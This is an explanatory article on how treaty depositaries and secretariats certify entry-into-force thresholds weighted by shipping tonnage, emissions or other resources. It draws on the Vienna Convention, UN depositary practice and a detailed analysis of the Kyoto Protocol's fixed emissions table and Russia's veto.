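# How treaty depositaries and secretariats certify entry-into-force thresholds weighted by shipping, emissions or other resources

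## What is a resource-weighted threshold, and who announces that it has been met?

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several States. States join it one by one after negotiations end, and it takes legal effect only when the conditions in its closing articles are met. Most treaties require only that a given number of States join. The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. A smaller group of treaties adds a resource-weighted threshold, which requires that the States that have joined together hold a stated share or amount of some resource, such as 55 per cent of a set of carbon dioxide emissions or 35 per cent of the world's merchant shipping. Negotiators have written such thresholds into treaties on climate, shipping, cocoa, copper and food aid. A treaty on artificial intelligence would also have a resource-weighted threshold if it took effect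 only once States with a set share of the world's computing power had joined.

A head count needs no statistics. A share does, and somebody has to choose the statistics, do the division and tell governments the answer.

### From adoption to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. Negotiators first adopt a treaty's text, which settles its wording. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds vote of the States present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind anyone to the treaty's main obligations, but the closing articles, including the one on entry into force, apply from that moment. Without this rule, a threshold would have no legal effect until the treaty had already met it.

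Signature usually comes next. For most modern treaties it shows only that a government intends to join, though a signatory must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The government then has time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The State joins only when it deposits an instrument, a formal document of ratification, acceptance, approval or accession. All four have the same legal result, but accession is for a State that never signed. The instrument goes to the depositary, the official, organisation or government that receives the instruments and announces when the conditions for entry into force are met. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties, and the Treaty Section of the UN's legal office does the work. The Section's *Treaty Handbook* (2012) warns governments not to confuse a vote in their own parliament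 with ratification at the international level. The Secretary-General normally records the deposit on the day the instrument reaches UN headquarters in New York.

A treaty becomes legally binding on the States that have joined it when it enters into force. A State that has deposited its instrument is a "contracting State" until then and a "party" afterwards. A government that ratifies early may spend years as a contracting State, with little more than a duty not to undermine the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, that duty ends if entry into force is "unduly delayed". Resource-weighted thresholds tend to lengthen this interval.

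### Why negotiators add a resource test, and what it costs

If entry into force depended only on the number of ratifications, forty States with hardly any ships could bring a shipping treaty into force, and it would govern almost no shipping. The United Nations Treaty Section explains in its drafting handbook, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), that further conditions ensure that States with significant interests in the subject, major financial contributors or States crucial to carrying out the treaty are parties from the outset. It acknowledges that such conditions normally delay entry into force.

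The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, has sometimes given a more hopeful reason. Its standard clause requires two ratifications, but 18 of its 40 maritime conventions require between 5 and 12, and some of those must come from countries whose merchant fleets reach a stated gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume. According to the ILO's *Final provisions of Conventions*, some of these clauses include a statement that they are meant to encourage early ratification. The two accounts are compatible. A shipping nation that fears being undercut can ratify more easily if it knows that the rules will not bind it until some of its competitors are bound too, though the wait for those competitors may be long.

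Resource-weighted thresholds can give large holders a veto. If a treaty needs States holding at least a share *t* of the resource, any State or group of States with more than 1 − *t* can keep it out of force by not joining, because the rest hold less than *t*. At a threshold of 55 per cent, the blocking share is anything above 45 per cent. The 1989 terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group required States accounting for at least 80 per cent of trade in copper, so States with more than 20 per cent could block entry into force. A simple requirement of 40 ratifications gives no State or small group this power, since more than 150 of the world's roughly 190 States would have to refuse. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) names 44 States that must all ratify, so each of them has a veto, whatever its size.

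Commodity agreements, in which producing and consuming countries jointly manage trade in a crop or raw material, show how hard resource-weighted thresholds can be to meet. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 required at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of the listed exports to join, along with importing countries with 60 per cent of the listed imports, so either side could block it. The United Nations noted in 2003 that five of the six successive cocoa agreements concluded since 1972 had not definitively entered into force. Drafters have learned to let the governments that have joined meet and start the agreement among themselves if the percentages are still missing on a set date. Governments did this for the 2001 agreement at a meeting in London in June 2003.

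### The parts of a threshold test

Any threshold set as a share of a resource has six parts, whether or not its drafters stated them: the resource, a numerator, a denominator, a measurement date, a source for the figures and a waiting period.

The resource must be defined precisely enough to be measured. "Trade in jute" could mean exports, imports or both, and the 2001 terms of reference of the International Jute Study Group define it as imports and exports combined.

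The numerator is the ratifying States' combined holding, so it depends on whose instruments count. A State that withdraws its instrument before the conditions are met is no longer counted, but a later withdrawal does not affect the count. Many treaties also bar double counting when a regional body such as the European Union joins alongside its own members. In a 1973 case, Fiji deposited the last of the ten instruments that the Special Protocol concerning Statelessness (1930) needed, and the Secretary-General announced its entry into force. But one of the other nine dated from 1935 and came from an earlier government of China, and a later Chinese government declared it void. The Secretary-General then treated the conditions as never having been met. Under a resource-weighted threshold, losing that instrument would also have removed China's whole holding from the numerator.

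The denominator of a percentage threshold is the total from which the percentage is calculated. It may be the world total or the total for a chosen group. The cocoa agreement's 80 per cent, for example, is a share of the exports of the countries in its annex. A threshold set as an amount, such as the ILO's fleet sizes, has no denominator, so growth elsewhere in the world cannot affect it.

A treaty can set the date for measuring the resources that count towards its threshold. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006, for example, uses 2005 as the reference year for consumers' imports. If a treaty sets no date, the amount needed to meet the threshold can change over time. The Secretary-General has long faced this problem with amendments that need acceptance by a fraction of the parties, such as two-thirds. He counts the parties as they stand when acceptances come in, including those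 that joined after the amendment was adopted, which the Treaty Section calls the "current time" or "moving target" approach. If a treaty had 90 parties when they adopted an amendment, 60 acceptances would have been enough on that day, but if 30 more States join, the amendment needs 80. The United Nations handbook therefore urges drafters to state the basis for calculating a percentage. The Secretary-General's practice concerns the counting of States and may not apply unchanged to tonnage or emissions.

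The source of the figures is the document or data set that the depositary must use, and treaties differ more on this than on any other part of the threshold.

The waiting period runs from the day the test is met to the day the treaty binds, commonly between thirty days and twelve months. It gives governments time to bring their laws into line and the depositary time to notify them. The exact wording of the period affects the date. The United Nations Treaty Section describes its counting method in the *Summary of practice of the Secretary-General as depositary of multilateral treaties* (1994). If the last necessary instrument arrives on 15 March, a treaty that enters into force "three months after" the deposit does so on 15 June, while one that enters into force on "the ninetieth day after" does so on 13 June. A State that joins during the waiting period normally waits a full period of its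 own.

### One treaty, four answers

Whether a threshold is met depends heavily on which denominator and date are used, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group of States adopts a treaty on the mining of a rare metal, to enter into force when 20 States accounting for at least 50 per cent of output have joined. In the year of adoption, the negotiating States mine 1,000 tonnes in total. Twenty of them, which mined 520 of those tonnes, ratify the treaty. Their share is 52 per cent, so the threshold is met.

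If the denominator is world output, it also includes 100 tonnes mined by States that took no part in the negotiations. The same twenty States then hold 520 of 1,100 tonnes, about 47 per cent, and the treaty misses the threshold. It also misses the threshold if the denominator remains the negotiating States' output but the figures are taken two years later. By then the twenty have raised their output to 600 tonnes, but a large producer that has not ratified has opened a new mine, and the group's total is 1,250 tonnes. The share is 48 per cent, although the twenty mine more than before. If a carelessly drafted clause allows the twenty States' latest output to be divided by the total for the year of adoption, the share is 600 of 1,000 tonnes, or 60 per cent.

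The deposited instruments are the same in all four answers, and a clause that specifies only "50 per cent of output" allows any of them. The third answer also shows that, under a moving reference date, a State outside the treaty can make the threshold harder to reach by increasing its own output. Conversely, a new mine in a member State might bring the treaty to the threshold on a day when nobody deposits an instrument. Drafters who want current figures must therefore also specify whether the depositary recalculates the share whenever new data appear or only when an instrument arrives.

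### Where the figures come from

Treaties have supplied their figures in five main ways.

| Way of supplying the figures | When the figures can change | A treaty that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table of each State's share, set at adoption | Never, for the purposes of the threshold | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
| Named publication | With each new edition, unless the clause names one edition | Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences (1974) |
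| Live count from outside data | With each new set of data | Ballast Water Management Convention (2004) |
| Formula or scale adopted by an intergovernmental body | When that body adopts a new one | Protocol on financing the European air-pollution monitoring programme, EMEP (1984) |
| Declarations by the ratifying States | When a State submits a new figure | Montreal Protocol (1987) |

The boundaries between these methods are loose, since a fixed table often begins as a set of declarations that negotiators then freeze. In practice, the methods differ in how early a government can work out the result. With a fixed table, any foreign ministry can list, on the day of adoption, the combinations of States that would bring the treaty into force, whereas with a live count it can only estimate them, because the shares may change before the last instrument arrives. The fixed table is more certain but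 less accurate, because it keeps assigning each State its old share even after the actual shares change.

### Who compiles, who announces, who relies

The people who compile the figures are often not the ones who announce that the threshold has been met. A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves a treaty or organisation, and its specialists usually compile the figures. The depositary receives the instruments, checks them against the figures and announces the result. The United Nations divides the work between its own offices in this way. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Division for Ocean Affairs carries out the administrative tasks and the Treaty Section carries out the depositary's. For the nuclear test ban treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency compiled the data on which countries had reactors, while ratifications go to the Secretary-General.

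Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's depositary keeps the original text, checks that each instrument is in proper form, informs States of new deposits, and tells them when the number of instruments required for entry into force has been reached. The Convention's list of depositary functions does not mention shares of a resource, so certifying those depends on the individual treaty's wording and on practice. According to the United Nations summary, the depositary normally determines the date of entry into force and must therefore verify that the treaty's conditions have been met. Certifying a threshold means determining and announcing, with legal effect, whether the ratifying States have reached it.

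The depositary now announces the date of entry into force in a depositary notification, a circular sent to all the States concerned. Governments use this date to plan when their new laws must be in place and when they can start holding other parties to their commitments. A wrong figure would therefore mislead every member at once, and the depositary is an impartial official with only limited legal power to settle a doubtful figure alone.

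## What may a depositary decide for itself?

Articles 76 and 77 of the Vienna Convention set out a depositary's duties. According to *More on the Depositary of International Treaties*, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts treaties, prepared them as draft articles 71 and 72, and a conference of States changed the texts in 1968 and 1969. The two articles largely wrote down what the UN Secretary-General was already doing, so his practice helps to fill gaps in them, such as the lack of rules on resource-weighted thresholds.

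### Articles 76 and 77

Article 76 lets negotiators name as depositary one or more States, an international organisation or that organisation's chief officer. The depositary's functions are "international in character", and it must "act impartially" even if the treaty is not in force between some of the parties or a State disputes how the depositary is doing its work. A government can be both depositary and party, so a shipping nation that served as depositary for a tonnage treaty would have to count its rivals' fleets by the same method as its own.

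Article 77 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists a depositary's functions, which States may change in the treaty or by agreement. One function is to inform States when the required number of instruments has been deposited. That wording fits a threshold that counts States. Under a threshold weighted by resources, the required number cannot be known in advance, because ten States with large shares might be enough where sixty with small shares are not. The words "in particular" before the list show that it is not exhaustive, so a depositary that calculates shares does not overstep the article. But Article 77 does not let the depositary choose the statistics, nor does it bind a State that disagrees with the choice.

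If a State disputes how the depositary has performed its functions, the depositary must bring the question to the attention of the signatory and contracting States or, where appropriate, the competent organ of the international organisation concerned. The article sets no deadline or required majority for an answer, and it leaves open whether an announcement already made stands in the meantime.

### From the instrument to the register

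A determination by the Secretary-General starts when an instrument reaches UN headquarters in New York. A government may hand the document to the UN office in Geneva for convenience, but this has no legal effect until New York receives it. The day New York receives it is the date of deposit, even if the checks take several more days. If the threshold is calculated from current statistics, that date could also determine which edition applies.

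The Treaty Section then checks the document. According to the United Nations' summary of depositary practice, the head of State, the head of government, the foreign minister or an official holding full powers from one of them must sign it. A trade minister without full powers cannot sign it, even for a trade treaty. The text must commit the State unambiguously, so the Secretary-General does not accept a letter stating that a government "intends to accede". If an instrument is defective, he asks the government to correct it and does not count it until the government has done so. However, he has no authority to check whether a government followed its own constitution before ratifying.

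The Secretary-General then does the tally and, if the new instrument fulfils the conditions, calculates the date of entry into force and circulates a depositary notification. Each notification has a reference number, which helps governments notice if one is missing. For example, C.N.270.1987.TREATIES-7 identifies the 270th circular of 1987 and the seventh that year on the treaty concerned.

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member States to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. The Secretariat declines to register a treaty before it is in force, but for this purpose it counts a treaty as in force if two or more parties apply it provisionally. Registration is not a second check on whether the treaty met its threshold. In one early case, a party registered an agreement and then reported that its entry into force had moved back by a year. The Secretariat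 let the registration stand and published the agreement with an explanatory note.

A depositary can correct a mistaken announcement the same way it made it. After the Chinese government wrote to him in the 1973 statelessness case, the Secretary-General circulated a second notification without a court ruling or a vote by States. If the parties disagree about a legal problem of this kind, the Secretary-General can only ask the General Assembly for guidance, according to the UN summary. The Assembly can then request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice.

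### Is calculating a share clerical work?

Calculating the percentage is clerical, but choosing the figures may not be. Treaties differ widely in how much of that choice they leave to the depositary, and those deposited with the Secretary-General leave anywhere from almost none to quite a lot.

The 1984 protocol on financing the EMEP monitoring programme left the depositary little to decide about entry into force. It required instruments from nineteen States or organisations within the programme's geographical scope, whose combined UN assessment rates exceeded 40 per cent. These rates were already available because the United Nations uses them to share out its budget. The Secretary-General still had to decide whether to include Switzerland, which was not then a UN member. He included it because the United Nations assessed observers on the same basis as members. Canada and the United States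 lay outside the programme's area, so neither their instruments nor their rates counted.

The convention that created the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the IMO, left the Secretary-General more to do. It required 21 States to become parties, including seven with at least one million gross tons of shipping each. When the 21 instruments were in, the Secretary-General saw from tonnage data he already had that the condition was met. He wrote to the Chairman of the new organisation's Preparatory Committee that he intended to announce entry into force on the basis of those data. The Chairman confirmed that the data were accurate, and the Secretary-General then notified the States. The convention entered into force in March 1958. The Secretary-General had chosen the figures and reached a result before consulting anyone, and he then consulted someone who knew shipping rather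 than every government.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was even more open. It would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven States or regional organisations, representing two-thirds of estimated global consumption of those chemicals in 1986, had joined. It gave no estimate and named no source for one. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), the Secretary-General announced entry into force only after information from the parties had confirmed that the requirement was met. The confirmation came in time for the Protocol to enter into force on the planned day.

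UN lawyers have institutional reasons for seeking this kind of help. In the handbook they give limited staff and resources as one reason the Secretary-General does not accept every treaty offered to him, and they discourage negotiators from giving him duties that do not belong to a depositary. For instance, a 1998 agreement on technical regulations for wheeled vehicles gave him the task of notifying governments about a compendium and a registry of regulations. The UN Legal Counsel classed this as administrative work, and the staff of the Economic Commission for Europe became responsible for it. By the same reasoning, compiling consumption figures or tonnage would be administrative work.

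### What the Secretary-General learned from reservations

The doctrine on whether a doubtful instrument counts is closest to settled for reservations. A reservation is a statement a State makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of some provisions for itself. If other States object to it, the depositary has to decide whether the reserving State's instrument still counts towards entry into force.

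This question arose in 1950 over the Genocide Convention, which needed twenty instruments to enter into force. Several instruments contained reservations, and other States had objected to some of those reservations. The Secretary-General could not tell whether the condition was met and reported the difficulty to the General Assembly. In November 1950 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the Court gave in May 1951. In January 1952 the Assembly instructed the Secretary-General to accept instruments with reservations without judging their legal effect, and to circulate the texts so that each State could draw its own conclusions. In 1959 it extended this practice to all UN conventions that did not provide otherwise.

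The Secretary-General still had to decide whether to count disputed instruments, though he was not allowed to judge them. For some years he announced entry into force on the condition that no contracting State objected within 90 days to his counting them. No State ever objected to the counting, but the procedure caused delay. The Convention on the High Seas entered into force on 30 September 1962 but could not be registered until 1 January 1963. The UN lawyers also came to think that withholding an announcement implied as much judgement as making one. They further reasoned that an instrument might be excluded from the count only if every other contracting State objected to the reservation and definitely intended to have no treaty relations with the reserving State. The Secretary-General therefore gave up the procedure and now counts every instrument he has accepted for deposit, whatever reservations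 or objections accompany it.

This rule matters more in a resource-weighted treaty, because a State with 20 per cent of the resource would add its full share to the numerator even if other States had objected to its reservation.

The point about delay also applies to disputed statistics, because a depositary who waits when governments disagree about the figures leaves the treaty out of force, which is what the governments disputing the threshold want. The solution for reservations works less well here. Counting every accepted instrument is a simple default that favours no particular State, but there is no such default for a denominator. World output and the negotiating States' output are both reasonable totals, and a depositary must use one of them.

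### When the text gives no method

If an entry-into-force clause requires ratifying states to account for 50 per cent of some resource but specifies no data source or date, a cautious lawyer would argue that the depositary must wait until the parties agree on a method. States consented to the clause they adopted, and an official who supplies a missing term may bind them to something they did not negotiate. The duty of impartiality also supports waiting if the choice of method would decide whether the threshold is met.

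Some of the Secretary-General's practice supports this view. In 1948 the United States ratified the constitution of the World Health Organization with a reservation, and he informed the parties that he was unable to decide whether it had become a member. He announced that the United States had joined only after the World Health Assembly, which had the power to interpret the constitution, accepted the reservation unanimously. Later, Senegal notified him that it was leaving two law-of-the-sea conventions of 1958, neither of which had an exit clause. He had no instructions from the parties, so he did not accept the notice for deposit. He circulated it and a British protest against it, and recorded the matter in a footnote to the official list of treaties.

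The opposing argument is that a depositary who must establish whether a condition is met needs some way of establishing it. If the text supplies none, the depositary must choose a reasonable method, or the clause will never operate. The Secretary-General has often interpreted unclear clauses on his own authority:

- The 1956 supplementary convention on slavery opened for accession "after 1 July 1957". Cambodia deposited its instrument on 12 June 1957, and he accepted it, because the drafting records supported a liberal reading.
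- The 1974 liner conference code required 24 States with 25 per cent of world tonnage, and set a separate six-month wait for States that ratified "thereafter". He took the word to mean after the threshold was met, since a State that joined just before the general date could otherwise find itself bound the next day.
- In 1997 North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. He concluded, relying on the Vienna Convention, that it could not leave unless all the other parties agreed, and he circulated his reasoning to them. Fourteen governments wrote to him about it, and thirteen stated that the Covenant did not permit withdrawal.

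All three were questions of law or wording, and he could draw on drafting records, the purpose of a waiting period or the Vienna Convention's own rules. Those materials seldom show whether a consumption estimate should include stockpiles, or which year's fleet register to use. When a case depended on numbers, he looked for someone to confirm them before taking a position.

Neither position works well in its pure form. If the depositary must wait for agreement, a State that wants to keep the treaty out of force could dispute the method indefinitely, because Article 77 sets no deadline or voting rule. So could a signatory that has no intention of ratifying. Even a State with 2 per cent of the resource would then have the blocking power that the clause reserves for large holders. Letting the depositary choose freely is most dangerous where reasonable methods give opposite results, as they did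 for the imaginary mining treaty.

The missing term makes no difference if every reasonable method puts the share on the same side of the threshold, and the depositary can then announce the result. If the methods put it on different sides, a sensible course would combine elements of the maritime and ozone cases. The depositary would calculate a figure, show governments the method and data, and invite objections by a fixed date. A serious objection would then go to the contracting States or a competent organ. The Vienna Convention does not require this procedure, but it is compatible with Article 77 and gives governments a chance to find mistakes before anyone relies on the entry-into-force date.

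### Depositaries that head a technical organisation

The UN Secretary-General tries not to take on treaties in a specialised agency's field. For many of those, the depositary is the head of the agency, whose staff know the subject. The IMO's Secretary-General is the depositary for most of its shipping conventions, and the ILO's Director-General receives ratifications of labour conventions. The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency is the depositary of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from States with at least one reactor that had already started up.

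An agency head who serves as depositary can check doubtful figures much more easily than the UN Secretary-General can. When ratifications brought the Ballast Water Management Convention close to its threshold in 2015, the IMO's Secretary-General could order a recount, whereas the UN Secretary-General would have had to find someone to do it. An established agency also has an assembly or council to which it can refer a dispute under Article 77, as the World Health Organization did. A new treaty such as the Montreal Protocol has no meeting of its parties to which a dispute could be referred until it enters into force.

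The disadvantage is that the same institution then compiles the figures and certifies the result. In 1958, by contrast, the UN Secretary-General had an outsider vouch for his tonnage data. A State that doubts an agency's count must complain to the head of the office that produced it. The agency will also often want its own treaty in force, and its head may have spent years urging governments to ratify it. The UN Secretary-General keeps more distance. He declined when a conference of parties to the convention against environmental warfare wanted him to send governments a letter encouraging them to join, because a depositary's role is apolitical.

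Technical knowledge does not settle the legal question of what a clause means. Tonnage figures were available to everyone in 1960, but the International Court of Justice still had to advise on which countries were the "largest ship-owning nations".

Negotiators could seek both distance and expertise by appointing two depositaries. Three governments shared the role under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, partly because some States did not recognise one another's governments. The Secretary-General refuses to be a co-depositary because the arrangement would duplicate work and the two depositaries' practices might differ. This objection is particularly strong for a resource-weighted threshold, since two honest depositaries using different data could announce different dates, or only one might make an announcement.

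### Can entry into force be undone?

Until the threshold is met, the total counted towards it can fall as well as rise. Greece accepted the maritime organisation's convention in December 1950, withdrew its instrument in March 1952 and accepted again, with a reservation, in December 1958, after the convention had entered into force without Greece. Once the conditions are met, a withdrawal does not prevent entry into force, even during the waiting period. If a treaty needs twenty instruments and one of the twenty States withdraws during that period, the treaty still enters into force among the remaining nineteen. The Secretary-General takes the same approach if a State ceases to exist after the conditions are met.

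Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force does not end merely because the number of parties later falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Genocide Convention, for example, ceases to be in force if withdrawals leave it with fewer than sixteen parties. The general rule mentions the number of parties and not their share of a resource, but there is no obvious reason to treat a share differently. A shipping treaty would therefore stay in force if its members' fleets shrank or a large flag State left, although the departure might make the treaty much less useful.

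Revised statistics are a harder case. Suppose a depositary announces that States with 50.2 per cent of a resource have joined, and a year later the statistical office corrects its figure for the same date to 49.7 per cent. The share has not fallen since the announcement; only the estimate has changed. This resembles the statelessness case, in which the Secretary-General concluded that the conditions had never been met. But there the doubt concerned whether a government had validly consented, and his correction came before the Protocol had taken effect. Statistical offices revise their figures routinely, and if every revision could reopen the question, no government could safely change its laws in reliance on the announced date. The threshold should probably be tested on the best figures available when the depositary makes the determination, and later revisions should not affect it. A gross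 error, such as counting a fleet twice, might still justify a correction, at least while the waiting period is running.

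## How did the Kyoto Protocol fix each country's share in advance?

Negotiators fixed the emissions figures for the Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force threshold before any government could ratify, so later revisions of the statistics could not affect it. Governments adopted the Protocol on 11 December 1997 as a supplement to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, an abbreviation also used for its secretariat). The Protocol limits the greenhouse gas emissions of Annex I Parties, the industrialised and former Eastern-bloc countries listed in Annex I to the convention, and sets no new limits for developing countries. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary.

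### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 set two conditions for entry into force. At least 55 Parties to the climate convention had to deposit instruments, and they had to include Annex I Parties that accounted for at least 55 per cent of all Annex I Parties' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Protocol would enter into force for them on the ninetieth day after the last necessary deposit. Brazil and China could count towards the number of Parties but not towards the percentage, which covered only the emissions of the industrialised countries in Annex I. The European Community's instrument did not count in addition to those of its member States.

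The article also defines the total as the amount that Annex I Parties had communicated, on or before the date of adoption, in their first national communications, the reports on emissions and policies that the convention requires. Later corrections to a government's 1990 figures therefore could not affect the threshold.

Read strictly, the definition covers only the denominator, the total 1990 emissions. A lawyer could have argued that a ratifying State's own 1990 emissions should come from its latest inventory, which would have meant dividing a newer figure by an older total. In practice, a table listing the emissions of each Party that had reported in time closed this gap.

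### A table outside the Protocol

The emissions table is on the last page of UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its third session* (1998), in an annex to the part containing the conference's decisions. The Protocol is itself an annex to one of those decisions and has its own two annexes, Annex A on gases and sectors and Annex B on each country's target. The emissions table is not part of the treaty, though it is easily mistaken for a third annex. UNFCCC's booklet *The Kyoto Protocol* reprints the table with a warning that it and three conference decisions "do not form part of the Kyoto Protocol".

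The Protocol's annexes are an integral part of it, and a change to Annex A or B needs acceptance by three quarters of the Parties. The emissions table has no such protection. Its legal force comes from Article 25, which refers to the amounts governments had communicated. If the secretariat had copied a number wrongly, the government's own report should therefore have prevailed, and the secretariat could probably have corrected the table without an amendment.

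The table covers 34 Parties, with total emissions of 13,728,306 gigagrams (a gigagram is a thousand tonnes). The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, Russia for 17.4, Japan for 8.5 and Germany for 7.4. Monaco had the smallest emissions, at 71 gigagrams. To reach 55 per cent, ratifying States needed combined emissions of just over 7,550,568 gigagrams.

### Countries with targets but no weight

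According to the table's footnote, the 34 are the Annex I Parties that submitted their first national communications by 11 December 1997. Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine have targets in Annex B but no row in the table, so they count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Ukraine's ratification in April 2004 therefore did not change the share. UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) leaves the percentage column blank for Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine, although all three had ratified.

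The cut-off also settled how to treat countries that joined the climate convention later. Turkey was on the Annex I list in 1997 but joined the convention only in February 2004. Without the cut-off, the depositary would have had to decide that month whether to include Turkey's emissions in the denominator.

The footnote also records a choice that Article 25 does not mention. The table leaves out carbon dioxide emitted through land-use change and forestry, such as the clearing of woodland, and the amounts that forests absorbed. Some governments had reported these figures, but they had used different methods. The exclusion was open to reasonable disagreement, since the governments had undoubtedly "communicated" the figures. But the published conference report settled the point in March 1998, before any State had ratified and before anyone could know whom the choice would help.

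The Protocol's targets and its weights are based on different measurements. The targets cover six gases, and a country whose land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 may add those emissions to its baseline, as Australia declared itself eligible to do. Some former Eastern-bloc countries could also keep the earlier base years they had chosen under the convention, such as 1988 for Bulgaria and the average of 1985 to 1987 for Hungary. In its proposal for ratification, the European Commission (2002) did not expect the Community's base-year emissions to be final before the Protocol was in force. If the weights had been based on those baselines, entry into force would have depended on figures that, for the Community at least, were not expected to be final until afterwards.

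Negotiators had also worked on the two subjects separately. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an article-by-article history written for the climate secretariat, lists one group that handled emission targets and another, under Takao Shibata of Japan, that handled institutions and final clauses. Depledge cautions, though, that negotiators made trade-offs among the articles.

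### How Russia came to hold a veto

At adoption, no single State held the share of more than 45 per cent needed to block entry into force. The United States, the largest emitter, had 36.1 per cent. Even the United States and Japan together had only 44.7 per cent.

This changed once the United States stayed out. The other Parties in the table held 63.9 per cent, but only 46.5 per cent without Russia, so Russia's ratification became necessary. In general, if States holding a share *a* have already refused, the share needed to block falls from 1 − *t* to 1 − *t* − *a*. Here it fell from 45 per cent to 8.9 per cent. Russia held almost twice that, but Japan, with 8.5 per cent, could not have blocked the Protocol alone.

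Australia also declined to ratify, which took away another 2.1 points and reduced the blocking share to 6.8. That gave Japan and Germany a veto each too, which they would not have had if Australia and the United States had both joined. A State's power under a fixed table therefore depends on who has already refused, even though its own percentage never changes.

The omission of Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine from the table probably did not create Russia's veto. If they had been listed and had ratified, their emissions would have been added to both the numerator and the denominator. For the ratifying countries to reach 55 per cent without the United States and Russia, the four would have needed combined emissions of about 2.6 million gigagrams, more than Russia's own 2,388,720. The omissions could, however, have affected Germany's ability to block entry into force. A further 180,000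 gigagrams from ratifying countries, slightly more than Romania's emissions, would have ended it.

### From Marrakesh to Nairobi

The United States had signed the Protocol in November 1998. In her 2008 legal history, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, Laurence Boisson de Chazournes explains that many signatories were reluctant to ratify before they knew the detailed rules on matters such as emissions trading. Talks on those rules nearly collapsed in December 2000. In her account, the withdrawal of the United States, the largest emitter, then spurred on the Protocol's supporters, who completed the rules at Marrakesh in November 2001.

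According to the dates in the United Nations treaty register, Iceland deposited the 55th instrument on 23 May 2002, which met the first condition. But only three of those 55 States were listed in the table, and their combined share was 2.5 per cent. The second condition was not met for another two and a half years.

The table below gives the running share calculated in two ways. One divides the combined gigagrams by the total, and the other adds the percentages printed to one decimal place in the conference report.

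| Date reached | Listed Parties that had deposited since the previous row | Share from gigagrams | Share from printed percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2002 | Romania, Czech Republic, Iceland | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 31 May 2002 | Norway, Slovakia and the 15 members of the European Union | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 19 December 2002 | Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Estonia, Poland, Canada, New Zealand | 44.1 | 43.9 |
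| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 | 44.2 |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 | 61.6 |

After Switzerland ratified, the ratifying States were 10.6 percentage points short of the threshold. Apart from Russia and the United States, the only Parties in the table that had not ratified were Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, which together accounted for 2.1 per cent of emissions. So long as the United States refused to ratify, Russia's ratification was both necessary and sufficient to reach the threshold.

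Russia handed its instrument to Secretary-General Kofi Annan in Nairobi, where the Security Council was meeting, and the register gives that day, 18 November 2004, as the date of deposit. His office normally counts an instrument only from its arrival in New York, but here the depositary himself was in Kenya. In a statement that the United Nations published as *Entry into force of Kyoto Protocol, following Russia's ratification, historic step forward* (2004), he announced at once that the Protocol would enter into force "90 days from tomorrow, on 16 February 2005", counting 19 November as the first day. Unlike his predecessor with the Montreal Protocol, he did not need to ask anyone to confirm the share.

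The climate secretariat's press release, published in Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004), gave the number of Parties as 128 and the number of countries with binding targets as thirty. It listed Australia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and the United States as the only industrialised countries that had not ratified, but Croatia, which has a target, had not ratified either. The figure of thirty matches the number of ratifying States in the emissions table but leaves out Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine, which had ratified and had targets. Staff had apparently mistaken the table for a list of countries with obligations.

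### Is the final share 61.6 or 61.8 per cent?

The UNFCCC status list of November 2005 gave a total of 61.6 per cent, which the secretariat had calculated by adding the rounded percentages printed for each Party. Dividing the combined emissions of all the listed Parties except the United States and Australia, 8,482,319 gigagrams, by the total of 13,728,306 gives 61.8 per cent. Liechtenstein had joined by the time of the list and Monaco had not, but both are so small that their printed percentages are 0.0. Rounding is also why the individual percentages in the 1998 table add up to 99.8, although the printed total is 100.0.

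An error of 0.2 points made no difference when the ratifying States were almost seven points above the threshold, but it could have decided a closer case. If the United States, Japan and Norway had stayed out and every other Party in the table had joined, the joining Parties' emissions in gigagrams would have come to 55.09 per cent of the total, enough to meet the threshold, but their printed percentages would have added up to 54.9, which is too low.

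Article 25 refers to emissions and has no rounding rule, so a depositary should add the unrounded amounts in gigagrams, divide the sum by the total and compare the unrounded result with 55 per cent. By that method, 54.96 per cent does not meet the threshold, even though it rounds to 55.0.

### What the fixed table gained and cost

The strongest argument for a fixed table is that it reduces certification to addition. The conference report, published soon after the Protocol opened for signature, listed all 34 shares, so governments could add them up themselves and catch mistakes. *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), an article in a Japanese environmental policy journal, gave Russia's share as 17.9 per cent, half a percentage point too high, and anyone with the conference report could have corrected it.

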